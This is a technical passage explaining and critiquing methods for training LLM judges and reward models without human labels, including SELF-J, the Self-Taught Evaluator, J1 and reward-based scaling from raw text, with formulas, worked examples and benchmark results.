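### How SELF-J makes its training scores

Ye and Ng designed SELF-J to avoid copying a stronger model's scores. The method has six steps:

1. The responder answers a prompt that already has a reference answer.
2. The responder rates its own response from 1 to 10, with the reference in view.
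3. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, processes the response and the reference. The system measures how similar the two lists are and converts the result to the same scale from 1 to 10.
4. The system takes a weighted average of the self-rating and the similarity score.
5. It adjusts the averages so that every whole number from 1 to 10 is equally common in the training set, then subtracts 1 to get labels from 0 to 9.
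6. A judge learns to predict the label from the prompt and the response alone.

The weighted average is

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

where z₁ is the self-rating, z₂ is the similarity score and α is a number between 0 and 1. To choose α, the developer tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps the value whose averages correlate best with trusted scores for 150 responses.

Suppose a responder says to boil an egg for six minutes and rates this answer 8 after reading the reference. The reference is much longer, so the similarity score is only 5. With α = 0.6, the average is

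0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8

If 6.8 is higher than 74% of the averages in the training set, the answer belongs in the eighth of ten equal groups. Its adjusted score is 8 and its label is 7.

After the last adjustment, a label of 7 means that the response is better than about 70% of the same responder's answers, whether those answers are good or terrible. Ye and Ng train a separate judge for each responder, so an answer that gets a 7 from a weak chatbot's judge may be worse than one that gets a 7 from a strong chatbot's judge.

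Combining the two scores helps because they have different errors. "Boil it for six minutes" and "Boil it for twelve minutes" are nearly the same sentence, so an embedding model may give them a high similarity score even though one is wrong. A responder comparing its answer with the reference can detect the different number. But self-ratings are noisy, and a responder may misinterpret the reference or rate its own answer too highly.

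Ye and Ng also give a theoretical reason for using both. If many reference answers were available, the probability of a score z would be

q(z | x, y′) = Σᵢ q(z | x, yᵢ, y′) · q(yᵢ | x, y′)

where x is the prompt, y′ is the response and yᵢ is one of the reference answers. This averages the scores the response would get against each reference, giving more weight to references that fit the response. Ye and Ng use a single reference and treat similarity as the weight. But a weight should multiply the rating, and SELF-J adds the two instead. The derivation suggests that both scores matter, while the case for averaging them comes from the experiments.

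### Learning to score without the reference

A judge in use rarely has a reference answer, but it has one for every training example. SELF-J takes advantage of this by training one network to score responses both ways. The loss for an example with label z is

−log p(z | x, y′, y) − β log p(z | x, y′) + γ KL[p(z | x, y′) ‖ p(z | x, y′, y)]

where y is the reference answer. The first term trains the network to predict the label with the reference, and the second trains it to predict the label without. The third uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. It pulls the predictions made without the reference toward those made with it, and the system prevents it from pulling the other way. Ye and Ng call this self-distillation, because the same network is both teacher and student. They set β to 2 and γ to 0.3.

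To continue the example, suppose the label is 7. With the reference, the network splits its probability evenly between 7 and 5. Without it, the network gives 0.3 to 7 and 0.7 to 5. The three terms are then 0.69, 2.41 and 0.02, for a total loss of 3.13 when calculated from the unrounded terms. The third term is small here because the two predictions are similar. It is useful because the teacher's probabilities contain information that the label lacks, in this case that 5 was also plausible.

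### How closely SELF-J agreed with GPT-4

Ye and Ng tested five responders: Vicuna-13b, WizardLM-13b, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, and a 13-billion-parameter model they had tuned. Each responder had its own judge and answered 30,000 training prompts on everyday questions, code and academic subjects. Ye and Ng then compared the judges' scores with GPT-4's on 850 test prompts. The table shows the Pearson correlation for each method, averaged over the five responders and multiplied by 100.

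| Method | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained self-evaluation | 11.5 | 47.9 |
| Perplexity | 11.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.6 | 70.4 |
| Sampling variance | 41.1 | – |
| Auto-J | 43.5 | – |
| Judge trained on self-ratings only | 45.3 | – |
| Judge trained on similarity only | 47.4 | – |
| UltraRM | 53.0 | – |
| SELF-J without self-distillation | 54.6 | – |
| SELF-J | 58.7 | 70.3 |

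Perplexity and sampling variance are older ways to estimate a model's confidence in its answer, and neither needs training. Perplexity is higher when the model assigned low probabilities to the words in its answer. It is a poor guide to quality, probably because a fluent sentence is predictable whether or not it is correct. For the larger Llama model, the correlation with quality was slightly negative.

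Sampling variance measures how much the responder's answers to the same prompt differ. The responder writes three more answers, and an embedding model measures how similar each one is to the original. If the new answers also give about six minutes, the original is probably based on something the responder learned. If they give four, nine and fifteen, it is probably a guess. This simple check came close to Auto-J, with a score of 41.1.

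The responders' ratings of their own answers barely correlated with GPT-4's ratings when the responders had no reference answer. Adding one raised the correlation from 11.5 to 47.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo improved even more. Averaging the self-ratings with the similarity scores raised the correlation to 60.0, which shows that the two make different mistakes. The exact value of α mattered little, since most values between 0 and 1 beat using either score alone.

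When the trained judge, SELF-J, was given the reference, its correlation was 70.3, ten points higher than that of the averaged scores used as its training labels. Ye and Ng attribute this to language models' ability to generalize from noisy data. Random errors in the labels can't be predicted from the text, so training on thousands of examples tends to average them out.

Self-distillation added four points. The comparison doesn't show which part helped, because the version without self-distillation dropped both the KL term and the training to score with a reference. SELF-J didn't have the highest correlation in every case. For the larger Llama model, its correlation was 61.7, compared with 62.7 for UltraRM.

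All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers, supplied the 150 scores used to choose α, and scored the test responses. It could see its own reference answer when it scored each response, so it may have favored responses that resembled that answer. SELF-J's labels are also higher for responses that resemble the reference answer. This gives SELF-J an advantage over UltraRM and Auto-J that might shrink in a test against human ratings.

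SELF-J's training labels include no GPT-4 scores, so Ye and Ng describe it as independent of GPT-4, but the judge still depended on 30,000 GPT-4 answers. Human-written answers could replace these, but Ye and Ng couldn't afford them. OpenAI's models also supplied the embeddings and extracted the ratings when a responder didn't follow the required format.

A judge can also raise its correlation across different prompts by recognizing hard questions. GPT-4 gave the team's own responder an average of 5.3 for code, 6.4 for everyday questions and 7.5 for academic ones. A judge could therefore get part of its correlation by giving low scores to anything about code, without checking the response. This wouldn't help it choose between responses to the same prompt. In best-of-32 selection, which depends only on that choice, the judge trained on self-ratings alone did better than SELF-J.

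### Predicting another model's scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* trains a responder to predict the scores that an external judge, GPT-5.4, will give its answers. It starts from base models, which have not been trained as chatbots, and mainly uses Qwen3-4B-Base. After each answer, the responder writes five scores from 0 to 9, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scores the same answer without seeing these predictions.

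Training alternates between two phases. The first is reinforcement learning, with a reward for good answers and accurate predictions:

r = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − m/9)²

Here q is GPT-5.4's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9, and m is the average gap between the predicted and actual scores across all five qualities. If the responder leaves out the scores or writes them in the wrong format, the reward is −1.

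Two answers from the paper show how the formula works. When asked what type of rifle an AK-47 is, the base model wrongly called it a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. It predicted scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, but GPT-5.4 gave 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The average gap is 3.4, and the reward would be 0.40. The trained model answered correctly and predicted 8, 8, 8, 3 and 2, while GPT-5.4 gave 8, 9, 9, 3 and 4. Its reward would be 0.92.

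Squaring the second term discourages safe guesses. Without the square, a responder that always predicted middling scores could collect most of the reward for accuracy. An average gap of 4 points would earn 0.56 of that reward without the square and 0.31 with it.

The second phase trains only the responder's score predictions. The system takes answers from the first phase, replaces the predicted scores with GPT-5.4's scores, and computes the loss on the score tokens alone. Most answers get middling scores, so the system also selects examples evenly across low, medium and high scores for each quality.

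The two phases repeat 15 times with the same 160 prompts. A version that used only reinforcement learning took about 5,000 prompts, and the paper presents the smaller number as evidence that the ability needs little training. But the method still needs many labels. The responder writes eight answers to each prompt in every repetition, or 19,200 in total, and GPT-5.4 gives five scores to each correctly formatted answer.

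The paper measures the predictions' accuracy with the expression used in the reward, (1 − m/9)², and calls it calibration. On prompts from HelpSteer2, calibration rose from 0.632 in the base model to 0.731 after training, which means the typical gap fell from about 1.8 points to 1.3. The reinforcement-only version reached 0.675. On three other benchmarks, the trained model scored 0.609 to 0.746, up from 0.504 to 0.702. Its answers also improved, with GPT-5.4 preferring them to the base model's in 52% to 59% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

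Training on the judge's scores seems to account for much of the improvement in calibration. Without the reinforcement learning updates, calibration on HelpSteer2 still rose to 0.696, but the answers did not improve. The answers got worse when the second phase used whole answers for training instead of just the scores.

Calibration also improved against judges that weren't used in training, rising from 0.585 to 0.670 against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HelpSteer2, and from 0.651 to 0.709 against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This suggests that the responder learned something about quality that language models agree on, and not only how GPT-5.4 scores responses. The team didn't test the predictions against human preferences, and ran each version of the training only once.

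Where human ratings were available, GPT-5.4's prompt included other responses to the same question with their human scores, and instructions to use them to calibrate its own scores. The training prompts came from HelpSteer2, which has human ratings. The labels still count as pseudo-labels because no person scored the responder's own answers, but part of what the responder learned may have come from the human raters.

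### Is the ability already there?

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* mainly argues that a base model can already judge its own answers and that training only brings the ability out. Given a few examples of the format, the untrained Qwen model made predictions with a calibration between 0.50 and 0.70, depending on the benchmark. On HelpSteer2, GPT-5.4's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits chosen at random.

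Random guessing is too weak a baseline. A model that had learned in training that chatbot answers usually get high marks for coherence could predict an 8 every time and come close. It could also rank 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 as the most probable digits and often include the correct score without using the answer. A correlation would be more informative, because a model that always predicts the same scores would not show a positive one.

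Some results in the paper suggest that the base model was doing something like this. It predicted middling scores better than very high or very low ones. In a second published case, a user asked why the browser window in Anki, a flashcard program, kept crashing. The base model told them to clear their cookies and disable their browser extensions, which makes little sense for a desktop program. It predicted scores of 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, the same as for its answer about the rifle. The trained model also gave a mediocre answer, but it predicted 5 for both helpfulness and correctness, close to the 5 and 4 that GPT-5.4 gave it.

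Ye and Ng's figure of 11.5 for untrained self-evaluation also counts against the claim, although their responders were older and their prompt asked for one overall rating. The improvement after training is better evidence, because 160 prompts are too few to teach a model much about rifles or flashcards. The base model must already have had that knowledge, but it probably did not routinely use it when predicting scores.

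### What self-evaluation can add

Self-evaluation may not give a developer any new information, because a model rates its answers using the same knowledge that produced them. If it has wrongly learned that a runny yolk takes twelve minutes of boiling, it has no other source for checking an answer that repeats the error.

Writing and judging are different tasks, and a model can give conflicting results on them. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that a model may mark its own solution to a mathematics problem as wrong, or prefer a different option from the one it chose in a multiple-choice test. Such conflicts are useful if the judgment is right more often than the answer. Developers can't assume that it is, because the paper also cites evidence that some models are better at writing answers than at evaluating them.

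A model may also have relevant information that a direct question doesn't bring out. In Ye and Ng's experiments, asking responders to rate themselves without a reference gave a correlation of 11.5, while checking whether the same responders repeated their answers, with no further training, gave 41.1. Their uncertainty showed in how much their answers varied, but not in their ratings. A trained judge can provide this kind of information in a single run, without requiring three more answers.

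Training can also give a judge information about the responder. After 30,000 comparisons with reference answers, a judge may have learned that the responder often gets code wrong or invents book titles. The responder's own ratings might never reveal these patterns, because each rating concerns a single answer.

None of this gives the judge facts it lacks. Even after training, SELF-J's correlation was 58.7 without a reference and 70.3 with one, so the reference still supplied a good deal of information that the judge couldn't work out. The hardest errors to catch are those a responder makes every time. If it always answers "twelve minutes" when that is wrong, its answers don't vary, and it may well rate them highly. A reference answer exposes the mistake during training, but the judge may still miss it in use.

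## Response pairs written to differ in quality

A training label can also come from how the responses were written. If a developer has a model change "six minutes" to "twelve" in a correct answer about boiling eggs, the original should be the better response, and nobody has to compare the two. The label may be wrong if the change didn't make the answer worse, but it doesn't depend on the judge's current scores, so training on it can correct the judge's mistakes.

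### How the Self-Taught Evaluator works

The Self-Taught Evaluator is a pairwise judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Wang and colleagues, a team mostly at Meta, trained it on pairs in which the worse response answers a slightly different question. The method has seven steps:

1. A language model sorts WildChat prompts by type, and the team keeps 20,582 that call for reasoning, since these are likely to be hard.
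2. A model answers each prompt normally. This answer is the intended winner.
3. The same model writes an altered prompt, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and a good answer to it. This answer is the intended loser.
4. The current judge compares the two answers 15 times. It sees the original prompt but not the altered one.
5. The system throws out every judgment that picks the intended loser and keeps one of the others at random. If no judgment picks the winner, it drops the pair.
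6. The team fine-tunes the seed model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on the judgments that remain. This produces a new judge.
7. The new judge repeats the comparisons, and the team fine-tunes the seed model again.

Suppose the prompt asks how long to boil an egg so the yolk stays runny, and the normal answer is "Six minutes, then put it in cold water." The model changes the prompt to ask about eggs for egg salad and answers, "Twelve minutes. Cool the egg in ice water so it peels cleanly, then chop it." This answer is more detailed and works well for egg salad, but it would give the original user a hard yolk.

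The judge might choose the six-minute answer in nine of its 15 judgments and the other answer in six, because of its tip about peeling. The system discards those six and keeps one of the nine, perhaps one noting that twelve minutes sets the yolk. The training example consists of the prompt, the two answers and this judgment. The loss covers only the judgment, so the model learns to write the reasoning and the verdict, not the answers.

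Wang and colleagues trained a judge on pairs in which the worse response answered an altered prompt, and it scored 83.8 on RewardBench. The score was 80.7 when they used the simpler method of asking a model for a bad answer to the original prompt. A model told to write badly probably makes the flaws too obvious. An answer to an altered prompt can be as well written as the better response, so the judge has to check it against what the user asked.

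### Results over five rounds

The table shows the percentage of the time that the judge picked the better response on RewardBench and HelpSteer2, and that it agreed with people on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, excluding ties.

| Round | RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 68.4 | 79.0 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 78.7 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 78.9 |
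| 4 | 87.7 | 71.4 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 71.0 | 78.9 |

On RewardBench, the final judge scored higher than GPT-4 (84.3) and slightly higher than a judge that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way on about 10,000 human-labeled HelpSteer2 examples (85.6 after one round, 87.0 after four). Mixing the two kinds of data barely helped, and the best mixture scored 85.8 after one round. A single-output judge trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8, so human labels were still at least as good when used differently.

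Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only 1.1 points, and the judge from round four agreed with them slightly less often than the seed model did. There may have been little room to improve, because the seed model was already close to GPT-4's 79.1 and people disagree with one another on comparisons like these. HelpSteer2 is better evidence that the training improves agreement with human judgment, because its labels come from human ratings of ordinary responses and accuracy there rose by 5.5 points.

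### Why the first round helped most

On RewardBench, the first round of training added 8.5 points and the fifth added 0.6. Much of the first gain seems to come from learning how to compare two answers and reach a verdict, which a model needs to learn only once, whatever the pairs are about. Wang and colleagues also trained the seed model for one round on pairs from each of three other sources separately, covering school mathematics, coding and safety. Each source raised the overall score by about four points. The mathematics pairs even raised accuracy on safety comparisons from 69.2% to 79.4%.

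In the first round, the seed model, Llama, also learned partly from another model, because Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, wrote the answers and the first set of judgments. When Llama judged Mixtral's pairs, it scored 80.0 after one round of training, and when it both wrote and judged the pairs, it scored 81.4. Without Mixtral's judgments, the first gain would therefore have been 4.6 to 6.0 points, still larger than any later gain.

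Later rounds have less useful training data, because the judge learns little from repeating pairs it already gets right, and a new pair can enter the training set only if all 15 earlier judgments of it failed. The test also had less room for improvement after the first round. About half of the first gain came from safety comparisons, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 85.7% and then only to 91.5% over the next four rounds. Most of the later gain came from difficult chat comparisons, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 84.2%. Accuracy on reasoning comparisons fell slightly after the first round, from 82.6% to 81.0%, even though every training prompt called for reasoning.

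### J1: from pairs to single scores

The Self-Taught Evaluator only compares responses, but a developer who wants to withhold weak answers needs to score each answer on its own. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same kind of pair can train a judge that scores one response at a time. In 17,000 of its 22,000 training pairs, the worse response answers an altered WildChat prompt. In the other 5,000, it reaches the wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The mathematics pairs require an answer key, but no person judged the responses.

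J1 learns by reinforcement learning, with five judgments for each training prompt. To train the pointwise version, the system splits each pair and has the judge score the two responses in separate runs, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place allowed. The reward depends on both scores:

R = 1 if s(winner) > s(loser), and 0 otherwise

If the six-minute answer gets 8.5 and the twelve-minute answer gets 3, the reward is 1. It is also 1 if they get 8.5 and 8.4, but 0 if both get 9. Like human comparisons, these pairs don't establish how good a response must be to earn an 8. The judging prompt gives some guidance by asking the judge to describe an ideal answer and compare the response with it. J1 scored most responses between 8 and 10.

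The pairwise judge receives a reward for picking the better response. To discourage it from favoring whichever response comes first, the system can give the reward only if the judge picks the better response in both orders.

Whitehouse and colleagues compared the two versions on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with known right answers. The table gives percentages for two judges each trained on one task and a third trained on both. The first column averages the pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders, and the second counts a pair as correct only if the verdict was right in both.

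| Judge | Pairwise, average | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pointwise, winner scored higher | Pointwise, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-70B | 72.6 | 61.2 | 65.0 | 13.7 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | 74.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 | 13.0 |
| J1-Qwen-32B, both tasks | 76.5 | 67.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 |

How pointwise judging compares with pairwise judging depends on which pairwise column is used. The pairwise average gives credit for verdicts that were correct in only one order of the responses, while the pointwise figure counts every tie as a failure. With ties broken at random, the pointwise judges would score about 72, 76 and 76, nearly the same as the pairwise averages. Seeing both responses at once therefore seems to help very little on questions with right answers.

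Ties lowered accuracy more on human preferences. With one score per response, the pointwise Llama judge gave the preferred response a higher score in only 50.6% of comparisons. Averaging 32 scores for each response raised this to 65.1%, and raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.0% to 74.8%. Averaging helps because it approximates the expected score, which produces fewer ties, but it requires running the judge 32 times for each response.

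The size of the gain depended on the seed model. Pairwise training raised Llama-3.3-70B's average over five benchmarks from 64.3 to 75.0. Qwen3-32B, which had already learned to reason at length, rose from 77.3 to 80.8 after training on both tasks. Reinforcement learning accounts for only a small part of Llama's improvement, since EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that learned from the same kind of data by a simpler method, averaged 73.2. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a newer judge, PaTaRM, that also uses reinforcement learning to learn single scores from pairs.

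### Judges for images

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, extends the approach to responses about images. The seed model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, writes the responses, spoils some of them and judges the results, with no help from another model. Each round has three stages:

1. The model builds pairs from questions about images. For captions and other long answers, it rewrites a response with one or two details changed, keeping the style and length the same. For questions with short answers, it answers 16 times. The most common answer becomes the winner if at least five of the 16 agree, and a different answer, picked at random, becomes the loser.
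2. The current judge compares each pair in both orders. The system keeps its reasoning only if it picks the intended winner both times.
3. The team fine-tunes the current judge on the reasoning that was kept, instead of going back to the seed model.

After four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3% to 53.8%, according to the paper's detailed results, though its abstract gives the final figure as 51%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53.6% and GPT-4o 62.4%. The test seems hard, since random guessing would get about half of the comparisons right. On Multimodal RewardBench, the judge improved only from 49.9% to 53.9%, well below Claude's 72.1%, so the paper's claim that the judge often beats much larger models depends on the VL-RewardBench results.

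The judge improved most on the kinds of error it was trained on. Its accuracy rose from 30.4% to 51.4% on comparisons that test for invented details, which are close to the planted errors, but only from 31.7% to 32.9% on safety comparisons. The team had not asked the model to write harmful or biased responses, so the judge was never trained to reject them.

### When the intended loser is just as good

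All of these methods assume that the response meant to be worse is worse. This may not hold, as in an example that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate their judge's reasoning. The prompt asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses give 35% and show the same working, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judge finds no errors in either, then prefers the first for using "the more specific term". The altered prompt must have asked for essentially the same calculation. Training on such a judgment teaches the model to find reasons for a preference when the responses are equally good.

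Filtering doesn't catch these cases. If each judgment picks the intended winner with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

If two responses are equally good, the judge picks the intended winner about half the time, so the pair almost certainly passes the filter within 15 attempts. Even if the intended loser is clearly better and the judge picks it 90% of the time, the pair passes 79% of the time, and the system then keeps a wrong judgment. The filter therefore removes few bad pairs and mostly chooses between judgments of the same pair.

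How often such labels are wrong depends on how the pairs were made. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model spoiled responses by planting a specific flaw, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out something crucial. People checked 96 of the results and marked 92.2% as successfully spoiled and 1.6% as still valid. The rest were borderline or outside the checkers' expertise. This error rate is low, but the model had been told to plant a flaw that would invalidate the answer. Altering the prompt is a less direct way to produce a bad answer and probably fails more often.

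Labels can also be wrong because a model is worse at a task than the developer expected. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a Challenger that writes difficult tasks, a Solver that answers them and a Judge that scores the answers. It trains the Judge on two kinds of pair. In the first, the Solver's answer is labelled better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer well. In the second, an answer combined from the Solver's solutions to smaller parts of the task is labelled better than the Solver's direct answer.

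To test the labels, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs to Claude Opus 4.8. Excluding ties, Claude agreed that the Solver had beaten the Challenger 87.9% of the time in the first round, but agreement fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder and both models struggled. Claude preferred the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round. Claude can be wrong, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a low figure, so most of those labels were apparently backward. Agreement on these pairs passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%, once the Solver could reliably handle the smaller parts.

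The assembled answers still helped overall, since leaving them out of the Judge's training lowered the Solver's final average from 37.6 to 36.0. The good labels in later rounds seem to have outweighed the bad ones at the start. Starting the Judge from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model that could already judge quality fairly well, probably also helped.

### When planted flaws differ from natural errors

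An answer to an altered prompt is usually fluent and correct, but it doesn't answer the original prompt. Ordinary bad answers more often stay on topic and get something wrong. A judge could therefore do well on altered-prompt pairs by checking only relevance. That would not help it choose between two relevant answers, such as one that says to boil an egg for six minutes to get a runny yolk and one that says twelve.

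The RewardBench results give modest support to this worry. After four rounds, the Self-Taught Evaluator beat the judge trained on HelpSteer2's human labels on difficult chat comparisons (80.3% to 77.2%) but trailed it on reasoning (82.2% to 85.1%). The losing responses in HelpSteer2 are ordinary ones that people rated lower. Wang and colleagues' mathematics pairs, whose losing responses are real failed attempts, also raised reasoning accuracy more in one round than the altered-prompt pairs did. J1's mixture of the two kinds of pair is a sensible compromise, though it only works for subjects with an answer key. Developers can also build pairs from raw text or small edits, without asking a model to write the worse response.

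A response with planted errors may still be the better of the pair, because the intended winner may have natural errors of its own. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* makes this more likely by pairing the altered response with one that the model wrote separately. If the unaltered caption describes a red bus as blue, and the altered one gets the color right but the number of windows wrong, the caption labeled as better may contain the worse mistake.

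### What filtering discards

Keeping only the pairs where the judge picks the intended winner removes the pairs it finds hardest. The system kept 19% of the available data in the first round of training the image judge and 43% by the fourth. Some of the discarded pairs had wrong labels and should have been removed. Others had correct labels but the judge chose the wrong answer, and it most needed to learn from those. The system can't distinguish the two cases because the judge disagrees with the label in both. For example, if a judge always prefers the longer answer, filtering removes every pair that could correct the habit.

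Reinforcement learning doesn't fully solve this. J1's training algorithm compares five judgments of the same pair with one another, so if all five are wrong, none is better than the others and the judge learns nothing from the pair. A single-output judge like the one in *J-Zero* avoids this problem because it trains on every pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, which is largest for the pairs the judge gets most wrong. But a pair with a backward label then has a large effect too, so accurate labels matter more.

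Such a filter also checks only the verdict, so bad reasoning can pass. In one example from the image experiments, a response had copied a number from the picture with an extra zero. The judge correctly preferred the other response, but for its description of the font and layout, and never mentioned the wrong number. The team suggests that such cases may explain a surprising result. For questions with short answers, pairs labeled by majority vote produced better judges than pairs labeled from an answer key, by 8.6% on one test and 9.5% on another. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since more of the majority-vote pairs passed the filter, and it shrank when the team used equal amounts. Bad reasoning is a less convincing explanation for the rest, because a judge can be right for the wrong reason on either kind of pair.

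A judge can also pick the right response because of where it appears. On RewardBench, the final Self-Taught Evaluator was right 91.1% of the time when the better response came second and 85.5% when it came first. Its filter tested each pair in only one order, so a judgment that favored the second position could pass whenever the better response was there. Requiring the right verdict in both orders, as the image judge's filter does, removes many of these judgments but also discards more of the difficult pairs.

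## Comparisons taken from raw text and small edits

A developer can also get comparisons without asking a model to write a worse response. The real continuation of a passage usually fits its beginning better than a continuation taken from elsewhere, so any collection of documents can supply pairs. Another way to make a pair is to change one word in a true sentence. Both kinds of pair are very easy to produce, but the labels only identify the original text, so what the judge learns about quality depends on how the originals differ from the alternatives.

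### Reward-based scaling

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained single-output judges on web pages about mathematics, a method they call reward-based scaling. They joined the pages into one stream and cut it into passages of 1,536 tokens, using the first 512 tokens of each passage as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the response. The judge learned to score each prompt's true continuation above the continuations from other passages in the same batch.

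The main part of the loss is the average, over every i and every j other than i, of

−log σ(s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ))

where pᵢ is the beginning of passage i, rᵢ is its continuation, s is the judge's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the true continuation labeled as preferred.

Suppose a batch has three passages, about the area of a circle, adding fractions and rolling dice. The judge scores every beginning with every continuation:

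| Beginning | Circle continuation | Fractions continuation | Dice continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractions | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dice | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row gives two comparisons. The true continuation leads by 2 and 1 for the circle passage, 2 and 1 for the fractions passage, and 1 and 0 for the dice passage. The six losses are 0.13, 0.31, 0.13, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.69, which average 0.31. The largest comes from the dice passage, because the judge does not yet score its true continuation above the one about fractions.

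Fan and colleagues add a score-centring penalty, which is

c × (average of s(pᵢ, rᵢ)² + average of s(pᵢ, rⱼ)²)

with c set to 0.01. In the example it adds only 0.025. If every score were 10 points higher, the comparisons would give the same loss as before, but the penalty would rise to 2.3. It therefore keeps scores close to zero, like the penalty in *Helping or Herding?*.

### Gains from 11 million tokens

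Each judge trained on 11 million tokens, or roughly 7,000 passages. The main test was RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. On most of its questions, the judge must pick the one good response out of four. The table shows how many points a judge built on Llama-3.2-3B gained over the same model before training. The standard recipe uses batches of 32, a collection called FineMath, cuts that can fall in the middle of a sentence, and the centring penalty.

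| Recipe | Whole test | Mathematics | Safety | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.7 | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Batches of 16 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Batches of 8 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Cuts only between sentences | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Text from InfiMM-WebMath | 5.3 | 14.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| No centring penalty | 6.4 | 16.9 | 5.9 | 8.6 |

These are the peak gains during training, and the peaks in one row can come from different points in training. Choosing each peak by its test score also somewhat inflates every figure.

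Before training, the judge's last layer has random weights, and five random starts averaged about 26% on RewardBench 2, close to guessing. The trained judge reached 36.2%, while a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on a model of the same size scored 74.7%. The best judge trained this way reached 57.0% and was built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained as a chatbot. The gains show that a judge can learn something about quality from raw text, including on safety questions that have little to do with mathematics, though this doesn't mean raw text can replace preference data.

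Larger batches help because they pair each beginning with more wrong continuations. A batch of B passages gives B(B − 1) comparisons, so going from 8 passages to 32 raises the number of comparisons from 56 to 992. Mathematics scores kept improving up to a batch size of 32, but scores on the other parts of the test improved little after 16.

The way the text is cut mattered even more. Fan and colleagues think this is because it changes how similar the wrong continuations are to the true one. Cutting only between sentences discards many stretches of text that don't fit, so the passages left in a batch mostly come from unrelated pages, and a judge can reject a wrong continuation by its topic. When cuts can fall mid-sentence, neighboring passages from one page often share a batch, and the judge has to follow the argument. Cutting mid-sentence also gives the judge a grammatical clue, since the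 true continuation has to finish the sentence. That clue alone would probably not help much on RewardBench 2, where the responses are not cut.

### Selection and training with these judges

Fan and colleagues tested the centring penalty in best-of-N selection, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write up to 32 answers to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the penalty, accuracy rose with N and then leveled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small N and then fell until the judge's choices were worse than picking an answer at random.

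Since drift in the scores from one prompt to another doesn't affect best-of-N selection, the penalty must have changed how the judge ranks answers to the same prompt. Fan and colleagues suggest that the unpenalized judge gives a few answers extremely high scores they don't deserve. A larger N makes one of these answers more likely to appear, and best-of-N selection always picks it. The penalty discourages such outliers because it grows with the square of the score.

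The Qwen judge was also used as a reward model to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork judge (41.9%). But the Qwen judge with an untrained last layer raised it to 39.9%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on anything the judge learned from web text. Similarly, accuracy on GSM8K was 78.9% before training, 81.2% after training with the untrained last layer, and 82.3% with the trained judge.

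Raw text may be more useful as a first stage, before training on human labels. When Fan and colleagues continued training on a mixture of standard preference collections, the judge that had first learned from web text gained 10.4 points on RewardBench 2, compared with 6.5 for the plain Llama model and 13.1 for its chat version.

### Captions with one fact changed

Several of the same researchers applied the idea to images. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a simple program to spoil captions from a public collection. The most common edit changes one word describing a color, number, size or position, so a caption that mentioned a red fence now mentions a blue one. Other edits shuffle the sentences, attach the end of another caption or substitute a different image's caption. The program uses no model and makes 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor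 core.

The judge is a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, with a linear layer on top, which the paper calls a head. Qwen3-VL is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change its weights. The head computes a score the same way as the last layer of other single-output judges, using the internal numbers from one of Qwen3-VL's layers, averaged over the caption's tokens. The smallest head has only 2,048 weights.

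The head works best when it reads a layer some way below the top, 12 layers down in the largest model. In one full test, moving it from the last layer to the best one added 5.8 points. Li and colleagues chose the layer by comparing scores on Multimodal RewardBench, so they used human labels to choose a setting, though not to train the judge.

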